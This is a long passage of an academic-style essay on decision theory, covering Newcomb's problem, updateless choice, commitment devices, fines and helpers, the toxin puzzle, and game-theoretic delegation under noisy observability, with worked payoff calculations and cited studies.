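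In the version that goes well, the agent has the stronger axioms but can check only proofs up to a certain length. It can't compute the predictor's unlimited search, but it can prove that the search is trustworthy, so that the predictor will find a proof of one-boxing if and only if the agent takes one box. It can then prove that taking one box leads to $1,000,000. It can't prove that anything leads to $1,001,000, so it takes one box and gets the $1,000,000.

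In the other version, the predictor has the stronger axioms and the limited search, and the agent can search for any length of time. The agent can follow the predictor's whole search and find out what is in the box. If the box is full, the agent proves that taking both leads to $1,001,000. If it is empty, the agent proves that taking both leads to $1,000 and finds no proof of anything better. It takes both boxes in either case. The predictor can prove this quickly, so the box is empty.

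A reader pointed out that the agent in the second version can't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so taking both boxes might seem right. This is a reasonable defence of an agent that distrusts the predictor, but not of one that trusts it completely and has worked out the forecast, because step 2 still holds for that agent.

### Choosing before working it out

An updateless agent chooses the policy that looks best before any observation. This doesn't help if the agent has already worked out every mathematical fact it can, including the forecast. It has to choose from a state in which it hasn't yet calculated the forecast.

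Suppose the predictor has an hour of computing time and the agent has a year. The agent could spend its first minute choosing a policy and then keep to it. After that minute, it can't know what the predictor will conclude, but it can see that the predictor has plenty of time to reproduce the minute and learn its choice. If the agent chooses to take one box whatever its later calculations show, the predictor will fill the box and the agent will get $1,000,000, whereas if it chooses to take both, the predictor will leave the box empty and the agent will get $1,000. The agent therefore chooses to take one box, and it keeps to that policy even if it spends the rest of the year confirming that the box is full.

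The agent can also use a private coin. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% sure the agent will one-box, a policy of one-boxing 95% of the time averages $1,000,050.

*Two Types of Updatelessness* gives Agent Simulates Predictor as an example of an all-upside case, in which choosing by policy leaves the agent better off in the very situation it is in. One reader disagreed and thought that here too the benefit goes to a different possible self. If the agent calculates that the box is empty, taking only that box gets it nothing instead of $1,000. With a perfect predictor, an agent willing to do this never sees an empty box, because the predictor foresees its choice and fills the box. With a predictor that is right 90% of the time, the one-boxing agent averages $900,000, but in one game out of ten it calculates that the box is empty and still gives up the $1,000.

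### How much to ignore

The agent must think long enough to understand the problem but stop before it knows the forecast. In the example, anything from a minute to half an hour might do. Other problems allow less leeway. *Two Types of Updatelessness* discusses a counterfactual mugging in which Omega uses whether some large number is prime in place of a coin toss. How many primality tests should the agent run before it decides whether to pay?

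Suppose Omega picked a random number with 100 digits. It would have given the agent $10,000 if the number was prime, provided the agent would pay $100 if it wasn't. It now announces that the number isn't prime and asks for the $100. Paying is the better policy if the agent chooses from a state in which it thinks the probability that the number is prime is above 1/101.

| What the agent has checked when it chooses its policy | Probability that the number is prime | Best policy |
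| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | about 1 in 230 | refuse |
| It isn't even | about 1 in 115 | refuse |
| It isn't even or a multiple of 3 | about 1 in 77 | pay |
| It is a multiple of 7 | 0 | refuse |

The agent changes its mind twice during a few seconds of arithmetic, and none of these stopping points is obviously the right one. With an ordinary coin, the odds before the toss are at least a natural starting point.

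How Omega picked the number matters too. If it deliberately picked a large composite number that is hard to tell from a prime, the agent should refuse, however uncertain it is about the number. One reader suggested that the agent should therefore adopt the uncertainty Omega had when it chose the question. The essay's author at first resisted this, unwilling to pay for the sake of a world that only Omega took seriously, but later became less sure.

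The mugging can also be treated as a search for proofs, as in Slepnev's model of Agent Simulates Predictor, and one of the essay's readers tried this. The agent can find only short proofs, Omega can find medium ones, and settling the question about the number takes a long one. The agent pays, but not for a good reason. It can prove that if it pays, it gets $9,900 in total over the two possible answers. It can't prove what it gets if it refuses, because it can't rule out that the answer is easy to prove, in which case Omega might reward everybody. An agent that is too weak to settle the question also can't prove that the question is hard. The essay's author replied that experience may still give the agent good grounds to think so, which seems right, since people rely on the difficulty of factoring large numbers without having proved it.

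Choosing a policy too early is also dangerous, because an agent's beliefs after a few seconds' thought may be badly wrong, and a policy based on them may be terrible. The agent could choose in stages, using the first few seconds only to decide how to use the next minute, and that minute to decide how to use the next hour. This limits the damage, but the agent still has to rely on its first few seconds of thought to set up the later stages sensibly.

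One response is to be updateless only in all-upside cases. The essay suggests an agent might use one method with firm guarantees for those cases and a looser one, with compromises, for cases like the mugging. A reader objected that such an agent wouldn't stay that way. If offered the chance today to become an agent that pays Omega tomorrow, it would accept, because the coin hasn't landed yet and paying is a good bet. The author granted that consistency over time is desirable, but suspected that no agent can fully achieve it while still working out the consequences of what it knows.

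Different starting beliefs can also hinder cooperation between updateless agents. Suppose two of them must divide $100. Each can demand $60 or $40, and both get nothing if the demands add up to more than $100. An agent might choose a firm policy of demanding $60 whatever it learns about the other, or a flexible policy of finding out what the other demands and taking what is left.

Which is better depends on whom it expects to meet. Let h be the share of others who will demand $60 from anybody, and e the share who will demand $60 from a flexible agent but give way to a firm one. The rest always demand $40. The firm policy averages

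60 (1 − h),

and the flexible one averages

40 (h + e) + 60 (1 − h − e).

The firm policy is better when e is more than twice h. If both agents initially believe that h is 0.2 and e is 0.5, each chooses to be firm, expects $48, and gets nothing. Each policy was ex ante optimal given the beliefs of the agent that chose it.

More thought might have corrected those beliefs. But an agent that thinks longer may find that the other has already committed to demanding $60, and then the best it can do is take $40. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit early, while it still knows very little about the other.

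## A third party who binds the agent or changes its payoffs

If an agent ought to commit early but may not get the chance, or may not trust itself to keep its word, a third party can bind it or change its payoffs. A parent might lock the transparent box, or an employer might threaten to dock the agent's pay for opening it. Meacham points out that people use "binding" to mean either an extra option that takes an agent straight to the end of a plan or the willpower to carry a plan through. A third party can supply the option to an agent that lacks the willpower.

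According to Chris_Leong's *Pre-Commitment*, a commitment secures the million if the predictor can read it, and it binds the agent if the agent follows through. A lock on the transparent box binds the agent even if nobody has noticed it, so its value depends on whether the predictor can read it.

### What a lock is worth

In an invented example, a helper binds the agent before the forecast. The predictor is perfect except that it notices the helper only with probability v. If it notices, it forecasts what the agent must now do. If it doesn't, it forecasts what the agent would have done if left alone. The agent's average winnings in dollars are as follows.

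| | Left alone | Bound to one box | Bound to both boxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent that would take both | 1,000 | 1,000,000 v | 1,000 |
| Agent that would take one | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 − 1,000,000 v |

Binding a two-boxer to one box is therefore worth

1,000,000 v − 1,000,

which is positive when v is above 0.001. Binding a one-boxer to both boxes is worth

1,000 − 1,000,000 v,

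which is positive only when v is below 0.001. Binding an agent to what it would do anyway is worth nothing. At v = 0.5, the right helper gains a two-boxer $499,000 and the wrong one costs a one-boxer the same amount.

The helper doesn't need to know which kind of agent it is dealing with. If v is above 0.001, binding every agent to one box helps the two-boxers and doesn't affect the one-boxers. The helper doesn't need to know much about the predictor either, because only the average chance of being noticed matters. A helper who is 99% sure that the predictor sees nothing, and gives a 1% chance that it sees everything, should still bind a two-boxer to one box, for an average gain of $9,000.

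The threshold is slightly higher if the predictor is imperfect. If it predicts the act correctly with probability R, given what it has noticed, the helper changes the chance of a full box by v(2R − 1). At R = 0.9, v has to be above 0.00125. The predictor might also imagine helpers who aren't there, so a real helper's effect depends on how much more often the predictor "notices" a helper when there is one than when there is none. If those rates are 90% and 30%, a two-boxer averages $301,000 without a helper, and a real helper raises that to $900,000.

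These thresholds are tiny because the prizes are so unequal. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) quotes a game from Edward McClennen with larger thresholds. Row chooses whether to trust Column or take precautions, and Column then chooses whether to play fair or grab. Row's payoffs are listed first below.

| | Column plays fair | Column grabs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Row trusts | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
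| Row takes precautions | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Grabbing is better for Column whatever Row does, so Row takes precautions and both get 2. If a third party forces Column to play fair and Row notices, Row trusts Column and Column gets 3. If Row doesn't notice, Row still takes precautions and Column gets 1. If Row notices with probability v, Column gets 1 + 2v on average, so the arrangement helps Column only if Row notices more than half the time.

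### Fines and rewards

A fine leaves the agent free to take both boxes but makes it pay for doing so. Suppose that before the forecast a helper tells a CDT agent about a fine of F dollars on taking both. The agent weighs the fine against the $1,000 in the transparent box. Counting the fine, the helper's announcement is worth

−F if F is less than 1,000,

1,000,000 v − 1,000 if F is more than 1,000.

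A fine of $999 only hurts the agent, which still takes both boxes and pays the fine, and the predictor has no reason to change its forecast. A fine of $1,001 makes the agent take one box, so it pays no fine, and the arrangement is worth exactly as much as a lock.

Raising the fine further adds nothing if the agent never slips. But suppose it absent-mindedly takes both boxes 5% of the time, and the predictor foresees these slips whenever it has noticed the fine. A $2,000 fine is then worthwhile if v is above about 0.0011. A $1 million fine requires v to be above about 0.054, because the agent now pays an average of $50,000 per game in fines for its slips. A helper who cares about the agent should choose a fine just large enough to work.

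A reward of more than $1,000 for taking one box would change a CDT agent's choice in the same way, but the helper has to pay it to everyone who takes one box, including those who would have done so anyway. If the reward changes a two-boxer's choice, the agent and the helper together gain 1,000,000 v − 1,000, the same as with a lock or a sufficient fine. The agent gains from the reward even if v is zero, but its gain then comes entirely from the helper.

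An outsider could also fine people for taking one box. A CDT agent was going to take both in any case and ignores this. An EDT agent that knows about the fine reasons that if it gives in and takes both, the opaque box will be full only if the predictor missed the fine, which has a chance of 1 − v. It therefore gives in when

1,000,000 (1 − v) + 1,000 > 1,000,000 − F,

or when F is above 1,000,000 v − 1,000. At v = 0.5 that is $499,000. Below this, the agent takes one box and pays the fine. Either way, the fine never costs it more than a lock forcing it to take both boxes would.

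### Who should hold the penalty

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a contract that has to forbid outside penalties because they would work so well. A billionaire offers you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars if a brain scanner detects at midnight that you intend to drink it the next day. You don't have to drink it to get the money, which will be in your account hours before you are due to drink.

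You would willingly drink the toxin and be ill for a day if that earned you a million dollars. But you know that by tomorrow afternoon you will have no reason to drink it, so you can't sincerely intend to. Your son, who plans strategy for the Pentagon, suggests some outside help. You could promise someone who would never release you that you will drink it, sign an agreement to give everything you own to your least favourite political party if you don't, or even hire a hitman to kill you if you don't. Your daughter, a lawyer, then finds that the billionaire's contract excludes all such arrangements, along with hypnotists.

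Kavka concludes that our reasons for acting constrain what we can intend, much as our evidence constrains what we can believe. The million-dollar prize gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but no reason to drink it. A penalty for not drinking gives you a reason to drink, which makes the intention easy to form. The scanner doesn't need to detect the agreement with the political party, because it can detect the intention that the agreement produces.

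A third party can therefore affect a prediction through the agent's mind or through its surroundings. A predictor that reads only minds will notice a fine that the agent is worried about but not a lock that the agent hasn't discovered, while one that inspects the room might find the lock and miss the worry. The billionaire pays for intentions, so a secret helper who poured the toxin down your throat would make you ill without earning you the money. Newcomb's predictor pays for predicted acts, so a lock you don't know about can make you rich if the predictor knows about it.

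Kavka's son asks for someone who "would not later release you", and that is harder to find than it sounds. Suppose a friend holds a cheque for $5,000, to be cashed if you take both boxes. Once the predictor has filled or not filled the box, a friend who wants you to have more money will hand the cheque back. If there is a chance u that the holder will release you, and the predictor foresees whether this will happen, the commitment is worth

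(1 − u)(1,000,000 v − 1,000).

A friend who is certain to relent is useless.

The political party may be open to a deal, even though it has no wish to do you a favour. It gets nothing if you take only one box, so after the forecast you could offer it $500 to tear up the agreement, then take both boxes. Each of you would be $500 better off than if you had taken one box. But if the predictor foresees the deal, it leaves the opaque box empty, and you end up with $500, which is less than you would have had without the agreement. A hitman might also consider a counter-offer. The best holder is someone who neither cares about you nor has the authority to bargain, such as a bank clerk with written instructions.

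### The helper nobody was supposed to see

One-boxers gain $1,000 if a helper forces them to take both boxes and the predictor doesn't notice, so they may be tempted to hire one secretly. Some readers who wrote to Gardner's column had similar ideas. Robert Pitkin, a magazine editor, proposed that a numerologist called Dr. Matrix should walk in with a device for scanning the boxes and never open an empty one. Pitkin thought this would defeat the predictor, because it hadn't anticipated the choice and wasn't allowed to take it into account. Nozick replied by asking what prevents the predictor from taking this into account.

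That question rules out most secret helpers, because a predictor that can foresee what an agent will do about two boxes can often foresee that it will hire someone. If the predictor never sees the helper but foresees the hiring with chance h, then v is h. A one-boxer who pays a helper $500 to make it take both boxes expects to gain only if h is below 1 in 2,000. At h = 0.002 it expects to lose $1,500, counting the fee. Meeting the helper at night or paying in cash doesn't help if the predictor has already inferred from the agent's character that it would take such precautions.

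The secret helper does work if the agent had no part in arranging it. A meddling neighbour might burst in, for reasons neither the agent nor the predictor could have guessed, and push the agent's hand onto both boxes. The agent is then $1,000 richer, but it can't plan for this. If it leaves the door unlocked because it knows what the neighbour is like, the predictor can foresee the unlocked door.

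Another of Gardner's readers, Richard Miles, suggested that before choosing, you offer to sell someone else, for $10,000, the contents of whichever boxes you take. After the sale, you no longer care which boxes you take, but the buyer gets $1,000 more if you take both. If the predictor foresaw the sale and expected you to take both for the buyer's sake, the opaque box is empty and the buyer has paid $10,000 for $1,000. A sensible buyer would therefore offer very little unless you could show that you were already committed to one box when the predictor looked. But then the contents would be worth $1 million, and you would be foolish to sell them for $10,000.

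Two-boxers who hire a helper to hold them to one box have no need for secrecy. Before the forecast, a CDT agent would pay up to 1,000,000 v − 1,000 for the service, and more if the helper advertised. That may be why Chris_Leong's examples of formal commitments, such as talking about the plan in public or handing over a deposit, are so conspicuous. The entry contrasts these with "effective" commitment, the idea that in a deterministic world an agent is already committed to whatever it will do. On this view, the only advantage of a formal commitment is that it is easier to predict. That holds only for an agent that would have taken one box anyway, which would gain nothing from a deposit if the predictor could read it perfectly. A CDT agent also needs the deposit to change what it will do.

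### Knowing only how common helpers are

A predictor may know how many people the helpers have reached without knowing which ones. Suppose everyone in a town would take both boxes if left alone, and helpers bind a share b of them to taking only one. The predictor knows b and predicts the more likely act for everyone.

If b is 0.01, the predictor leaves every box empty and predicts 99% of the townspeople correctly. The people bound to take one box get nothing. According to Neal, the philosopher Isaac Levi saw in 1975 that a predictor can be right nearly all the time because nearly everyone chooses the same thing, without being any good at spotting the exceptions. So a helper can't tell from a record of 99% accuracy whether binding someone will do them any good.

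Once b passes one half, the predictor fills every box. The average payoff jumps from about $500 to about $1,000,500, but people bound to take one box get $1,000 less than their unbound neighbours, as they did when the boxes were empty. So everyone in the town wants to stay unbound while the helpers bind more than half of the others.

The jump disappears if the predictor fills each box with probability b. In a town of N people, binding one more person then raises everyone's chance of a full box by 1/N. This is worth $1,000,000 to the town and costs the bound person $1,000. Their own share of the benefit is $1,000,000/N, which exceeds $1,000 only if the town has fewer than 1,000 people. The arithmetic is the same as in the case of the ten thousand tickets, with one agent's possible observations in place of the townspeople. A charity that cared about the whole town would bind everyone, even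 if the town had more than 1,000 people and an inhabitant would refuse to volunteer.

The charity's plan also depends on when the predictor measures b. If it uses last year's figure, this year's bindings won't help this year's players.

### Imposing a decision theory on a population

The charity forces an act on people. Sjölander considers a policymaker who changes how they decide, perhaps through education or regulation, and asks which decision theory it would be best to impose on everyone. The answer comes from a causal model made of equations, in which each quantity depends on those that cause it and on a chance factor of its own. For Newcomb's problem, the quantities are:

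- background facts that the predictor uses, such as age, sex and education;
- the person's decision theory, which may depend on their background;
- the person's beliefs about the problem, which may depend on both;
- the forecast, which depends on background and decision theory;
- the act, which depends on background, decision theory and beliefs;
- the payoff, which is the small prize x if the person takes both boxes, plus the large prize z if the forecast was one box.

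An agent in this model is one setting of all the chance factors, and a population is a distribution over such settings. The equation for the forecast includes the decision theory, since a predictor might pick up signs of it in someone's eye movements, body language or brain activity. It doesn't include the act, because the forecast comes first.

To impose a theory, Sjölander deletes the equation for people's decision theories, gives everybody the same one, and recalculates everything that depends on it. The score of a theory is the average payoff that results:

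x × (chance of taking both boxes) + z × (chance that the forecast is one box).

People who follow CDT take both boxes. People who follow EDT take one, provided that forecasts and acts go together closely enough in the population. Let Δ be the amount by which imposing EDT instead of CDT raises the chance that the forecast is one box. Then EDT scores higher when

Δ > x/z,

and CDT scores higher when Δ is smaller than x/z. With the usual prizes the ratio is 0.001, the same threshold as for the lock.

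Predictions can be correlated with people's choices without depending on the policy people are taught. Suppose the predictor uses only library records from years ago, is right 80% of the time, and predicts that half the population will take one box. The records and people's choices are then closely linked, so EDT recommends one box. But teaching everyone EDT today doesn't change those records, so Δ is zero. Half the boxes will be full under either policy, so EDT costs people $1,000 each, as one-boxing did when the predictor read a gene. If the predictor also watches people's eyes and Δ is 0.3, the chance of a full box might be 0.65 under EDT and 0.35 under CDT. People would then average $650,000 under EDT and $351,000 under CDT.

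In Yudkowsky's version of the smoking lesion, imposing EDT's recommendation would increase deaths. A gene makes people more likely to chew gum and to die of throat abscesses, but gum itself protects the throat. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Someone who looked only at the overall statistics might ban gum. If half the population has the gene, 55% of people would die under the ban, compared with 48.5% if everybody chewed gum, because a law about gum has no effect on anyone's genes. Yudkowsky argues that Newcomb's problem has a different structure, since a CDT agent would resolve in advance to take one box but would have no reason to resolve to avoid gum. This is right if the predictor has yet to examine the agent. If the predictor uses old library records, however, a resolution made now can't change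 the prediction, so a CDT agent has no reason to resolve to take one box either.

The result depends on several assumptions, including that people's beliefs are correct, at least the ones their theory uses. It also assumes that theories recommending the same act to everyone produce the same forecasts, which rules out a theory whose followers are harder to read. Sjölander also proposes personal decision theory, under which people maximise their own payoff instead of the population's average. If 60% of people would be better off smoking and 40% would be worse off, CDT as Sjölander defines it recommends smoking to everyone, while the personal theory recommends it only to the 60%. Sjölander proves that no theory scores higher than the personal theory, so long as a theory affects payoffs only through the acts it recommends. Newcomb's problem breaks that condition, because the predictor responds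 to the theory directly. In that problem, the personal theory recommends taking both boxes and does no better than CDT.

The assumption about beliefs is questionable because it makes them true of the population before the policy, not of the one the policy creates. In the library example, people taught EDT take one box because past one-boxers mostly found a million. After the policy, everyone takes one box and half of them find nothing. There are no two-boxers left to compare them with, so the statistics no longer support taking one box, and pupils who learned of this might go back to taking both. Sjölander notes a related "touch of circularity" in EDT's use of probabilities that depend on what people will do, and answers that the beliefs come first and cause the acts. That explains how the policy could get started, but it doesn't show that the policy would last.

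Sjölander also allows for theories under which people should randomise. Unless the best theory is always to take one box or always to take both, Sjölander says, it lies where the chance of a two-box forecast rises at the rate x/z as people two-box more often. The worst theory can also meet this condition. Suppose the predictor simulates each person twice and fills the box only if both simulations take one box. The condition then holds for people who take one box once in 2,000 games. They average $999.75, compared with $1,000 for always taking both and $1,000,000 for always taking one.

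The model doesn't include a helper who binds a single person, but it is easy to add one as a further cause of both the act and the forecast. The helper's effect on the forecast is then v. So both Δ and v depend on the intervention as much as on the predictor. A predictor that had never met a pupil could learn about a national curriculum from a newspaper, but it might find no trace of the same lesson taught to one child in private. A high Δ for a national policy therefore isn't evidence that binding one person privately would do any good.

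A causal decision theorist can accept all of this, because a policymaker who imposes EDT to get a higher score is following CDT.

### The friend who can see into the box

Nozick imagined an onlooker who can see into the opaque box from its far side. In Yudkowsky's version, the onlooker is a friend of the agent who can't signal to it. Whatever she sees, she hopes the agent will take both boxes. But if she had had the chance before the prediction, she would have locked the transparent box.

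She can use the same formula before and after the forecast without contradicting herself, because she wants the agent to have as much money as possible in both cases. Before the forecast, if the predictor is sure to notice her lock, v is 1 and keeping a two-boxer to one box is worth $999,000. Afterwards, the lock can't change the forecast, so v is 0 and the same restriction is worth −$1,000.

Meacham lists some harmless reasons why an agent might want its later self to follow a different decision rule. An agent that has seen a coin land heads, and knows it will forget this before it can bet, would like its later self to bet on heads regardless. One that cares about people's happiness now but expects to care only about money later would also prefer its later self to follow a different rule. None of these reasons applies to the friend, who has forgotten nothing, cares about the same things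 as before, and knows more than she did. A causal decision theorist has to say that what has changed is what she can still affect, and this seems to adequately explain why she wants different things at different times.

It doesn't work for a friend who follows EDT. Suppose the predictor has already forecast whether she will lock the transparent box, and she can no longer affect the forecast but hasn't yet looked into the opaque box. She still wants to lock the transparent box, because doing so would be evidence that the opaque one contains $1,000,000. She changes her mind only when she looks, and she knows in advance that she will do so whatever she sees. If she is going to look before deciding, she will leave the transparent box unlocked, the predictor will have foreseen that, and a two-boxing agent will get $1,000. If she locks it without looking, she expects the agent to get $1,000,000.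 She would therefore pay up to $999,000 for a blindfold. Taking the blindfold off changes nothing that she can affect, so the charge of inconsistency is harder for her to answer.

An EDT friend who had known what was in the boxes from the start would never have had this trouble. Meacham discusses an agent whose earliest beliefs already include the boxes' contents, and points out that it never expects to get rich by taking one box. Its wishes stay consistent throughout, but it ends up poor if the predictor foresees them.

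In contrast, Schmidtz and Wright (2008) say in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* that seeing the money changes only their confidence that the choice doesn't influence the contents. If all they knew was that one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers about $100,000, they would take one box. If the opaque box then became transparent, they would take both. At these averages, a 1 in 800 chance that the choice does influence the contents is enough to justify taking one box.

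If they are right, the agent shouldn't need to see the money. Learning that a friend has been watching the box since before the agent began to deliberate should also remove its doubt that the contents are fixed, unless it suspects that causes can run backwards in time. It should then take both boxes, even if the friend tells it nothing about what is inside. But this doubt can't be why an EDT agent takes one box, since the agent may be certain that the contents are fixed. Being told what they are would change its choice.

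If the friend can speak, but only to give advice, she will say "take both" whatever she sees, so her advice tells the agent nothing about the contents. A CDT agent would take both boxes anyway. An EDT agent still takes one box, even though the friend shares its goals and knows more than it does. Ignoring her is less stubborn than it looks, because an agent that always followed such advice would always take both boxes, and a predictor that knew about the friendship would leave the opaque box empty.

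The friend has more power if she holds the key to the transparent box. Suppose she locks it before the forecast to make sure of the million. Once she sees the million through the back of the opaque box, she can gain the agent another $1,000 by unlocking the transparent box. But if the predictor had known she would do that, it would have left the opaque box empty. A CDT friend who foresees this will post the key to a stranger before the predictor arrives, while an updateless friend can keep it because she would leave the box locked.

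## Delegation games where the commitment is hidden or seen with noise

Once the friend has posted the key to a stranger, the transparent box will stay locked, but this helps the agent only if the predictor learns of it or works it out. Economists have studied the same difficulty with an ordinary rational observer in place of the predictor. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) treated bargaining as a matter of tactics, and Schelling's 1960 book discussed the advantage of binding oneself through a contract with a third party. For instance, a bargainer might send a delegate with orders to refuse anything but a good offer. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) summarises Schelling's two conditions for such a commitment to help: nobody can reverse it, and the other side reliably hears about it.

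### A delegate with secret instructions

*Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) uses a game in which two people divide $6. The proposer offers the responder either $1 or $5, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who bargains in person will accept $1, so the proposer offers $1.

The responder can now hire a delegate at a total cost of, say, $1. A tough contract pays the delegate only for refusing a low offer or accepting a high one. A proposer who has read this contract makes the high offer, and the responder keeps $4 after costs. A weak contract pays the delegate for accepting any offer. If the proposer can see the delegate but not the contract, a low offer earns the proposer $5 when the contract is weak and nothing when it is tough. On average, the low offer earns more than the certain $1 from a high offer if the chance of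 a weak contract is above one fifth.

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argues that under certain conditions a contract the other side can't observe doesn't work as a commitment, because the game has the same Nash equilibrium outcomes with or without it. A rival can't react to a contract it hasn't seen, so an owner who hires a manager picks the contract that does best against the rival's expected behaviour. The manager therefore does what the owner would have done in person.

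The conditions are that the owner and the manager have the same preferences over income and effort, and that everyone knows some contract would solve the usual problems of employing people, such as getting them to work hard. Katz thinks these conditions typically fail. The terms an owner includes to motivate or insure a manager may then commit the manager as a side effect. For example, a manager on a sales commission may cut prices further than the owner would. If everyone in the trade knows that managers won't work without a commission, rivals can expect the price cuts without reading the contract.

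Koçkesen and Ok point out that Katz's result also allows a tough delegate to secure the high offer. That offer is already a Nash equilibrium outcome when the responder bargains in person, because a proposer who expects the responder to refuse $1 does best to offer $5. But the threat to refuse isn't believable, since a responder who actually received $1 would accept it. A delegate with a tough contract would refuse $1, which makes the threat believable.

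The proposer still has to guess which contract the delegate has. One equilibrium is for the responder to hire nobody, because the proposer would take any delegate to be weak. Koçkesen and Ok find this belief unreasonable. A responder who hired a weak delegate and received the low offer would be left with nothing after costs, compared with $1 for bargaining in person, so a proposer who meets a delegate should conclude that the contract is tough. Game theorists call this kind of reasoning forward induction. Koçkesen and Ok reach a similar conclusion for a large class of games by restricting what players may believe after a surprise. They show that hiring a delegate is then the only equilibrium outcome if three things hold:

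- hiring is cheap enough;
- the original game has a Nash equilibrium that is better for the person hiring than the outcome without a delegate;
- the other side responds sensibly throughout that equilibrium.

They also assume that nobody renegotiates the contract once the game has begun.

Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, also describe cases in which a hidden contract benefits someone who could have played in person. The benefit depends on whether the delegate is given incentives or instructions, whether the game may be repeated, and how likely the other side is to observe the contract. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2011), in *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages*, describe the last factor, a positive chance of accurate observation, as a way to restore the value of delegation.

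In the $6 game, suppose the proposer reads the contract with probability v and otherwise assumes it is weak. A tough contract then earns the responder $4 with probability v and loses $1 with probability 1 − v, for an average of 5v − 1 dollars. If v is above 0.4, this is more than the $1 from bargaining in person, so the responder gains by hiring a tough delegate even if proposers who can't read the contract assume it is weak. Those proposers should therefore stop assuming this and make the high offer.

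Real proposers may not reason this way. In an experiment with a similar game, Fershtman and Gneezy (*Strategic Delegation*, 2001) found that responders got less when they used a delegate whose contract the proposer couldn't see. Proposers thought a delegate would be more willing to accept a tough offer, the opposite of what forward induction recommends.

### How slight noise removes the first mover's advantage

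Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that a commitment the other side observes 99% of the time can work no better than one it never observes. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example, which we can picture as a contest between two firms. The leader decides whether to expand, and the follower then decides whether to cut back. The leader's payoff comes first.

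| | Follower cuts back | Follower holds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leader expands | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader holds | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

Holding earns the leader 1 more than expanding, whatever the follower does. The follower's best reply is to cut back if the leader expands and to hold if the leader holds. If neither can see the other's move, both hold and each gets 4. If the follower can see the leader's move, the leader expands, the follower cuts back, and the leader gets 5.

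Now suppose the follower receives a report of the leader's move that is wrong 1% of the time. If neither firm randomises, the argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose the follower is certain that the leader will expand.
2. Any report that the leader held must then be a mistake, so the follower cuts back whatever the report says.
3. The leader can therefore hold and get 6 instead of 5, so expanding for certain isn't an equilibrium.
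4. Suppose instead that the follower is certain that the leader will hold. Any report of expansion must then be a mistake, so the follower always holds.
5. The leader gets 4 by holding and 3 by expanding, so it holds, and this is an equilibrium.

The leader ends up with 4, the same payoff as if the follower had seen nothing. The argument holds even if the report is wrong only once in a million times. It fails only for a perfect report, because a follower who receives one can't dismiss it as a mistake.

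Step 2 requires the follower to be extremely confident that the leader will expand, because the follower ignores a contrary report only if its initial doubt is smaller than the report's error rate. A follower who begins 99.9% sure should still be about 91% sure after a report that the leader held, and will cut back. One who begins 98% sure should be only 33% sure after the same report, and will hold.

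A small charge for looking can have the same effect as noise. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Várdy, 2013) shows that in many standard games, if the follower must pay a little to see the leader's move, both players get the same payoffs as if the follower couldn't see it. A follower who already knows what the leader will do won't pay to look. Morgan and Várdy also find that commitment regains its value if the players are not fully rational.

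### Leaders who are harder to predict

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reply that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ruling out randomising. If the leader expands 99% of the time and holds otherwise, and reports are wrong 1% of the time, then a report that the leader held is as likely to be true as false. The follower is therefore indifferent between its two moves after such a report. It cuts back after 49% of reports that the leader held and after every report of expansion. The leader then averages about 4.99 whether it expands or holds, so neither firm can gain by changing its behaviour, and the leader regains nearly all of its first-mover advantage.

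Oddly, the leader must break its commitment now and then for the follower to pay attention to the reports. The leader is also indifferent between its moves, so it has no incentive to hold exactly 1% of the time. Turocy finds another equilibrium, in which the leader expands only 1% of the time and has an average payoff of about 4.01. The equilibrium in which the leader usually expands exists only if reports are right at least three quarters of the time (or wrong at least that often, which is just as informative).

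Van Damme and Hurkens offer a theory of equilibrium selection that picks the outcome with frequent expansion. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, cite contrary work by Oechssler and Schlag, in which almost every learning or evolutionary process led to both firms holding. For games with more players, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, show that, except for special payoffs, a game with a little noise still has an outcome close to at least one outcome of the game with perfect observation.

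*The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information* (Maggi 1999) shows that the advantage of commitment can be restored without any randomising if the leader knows something that the follower doesn't, such as the leader's own costs. Even if the follower knows exactly what each type of leader would do, it may not know what this leader has done, so it has a reason to read the noisy report. When the noise is small, the leader does nearly as well as with perfect observation, except that some types may all behave alike.

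In Bagwell's game, suppose 2% of leaders always expand, another 2% always hold, and the rest choose freely. The follower then gives each action a prior probability of at least 2%, whatever the free leaders do. This is higher than the report's 1% error rate, so the follower always acts on the report. A free leader averages 4.98 by expanding and 4.02 by holding. In the only equilibrium, free leaders therefore expand and keep the advantage of moving first.

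Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer think doubts of this size are normal, since people are seldom certain about a stranger's preferences or good sense. They argue that commitment keeps its value if the observer either has a reason to look or can't help seeing. In another two-firm example, the follower sees the leader's move perfectly with probability p and otherwise sees nothing, and it knows which has happened. The leader gets 7 from a successful commitment and 6 when neither firm commits. It always commits if p is above 3/4, never commits if p is below 2/3, and randomises in between. A moderate chance of being seen is enough to make commitment worthwhile because a follower that has seen the move can't dismiss it.

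### What people do with a noisy report

Huck and Müller tested Bagwell's result with economics students at Humboldt University in Berlin. The payoffs had the same ranking as in Bagwell's example. A leader earned 4.80 German marks if it expanded and the follower cut back, and 3.20 if both held. The students saw these choices labeled only as left and right.

In the first three sessions, 40 students each played five rounds, half of them as leaders, and nobody met the same opponent twice. Reports were always correct in one session, wrong 1% of the time in another, and wrong 10% of the time in the third. Leaders put their decisions inside envelopes and drew numbered chips to decide whether the report written on the outside would be true. Followers chose before opening the envelope. A fourth session ran for ten rounds with 22 students and a 10% error rate.

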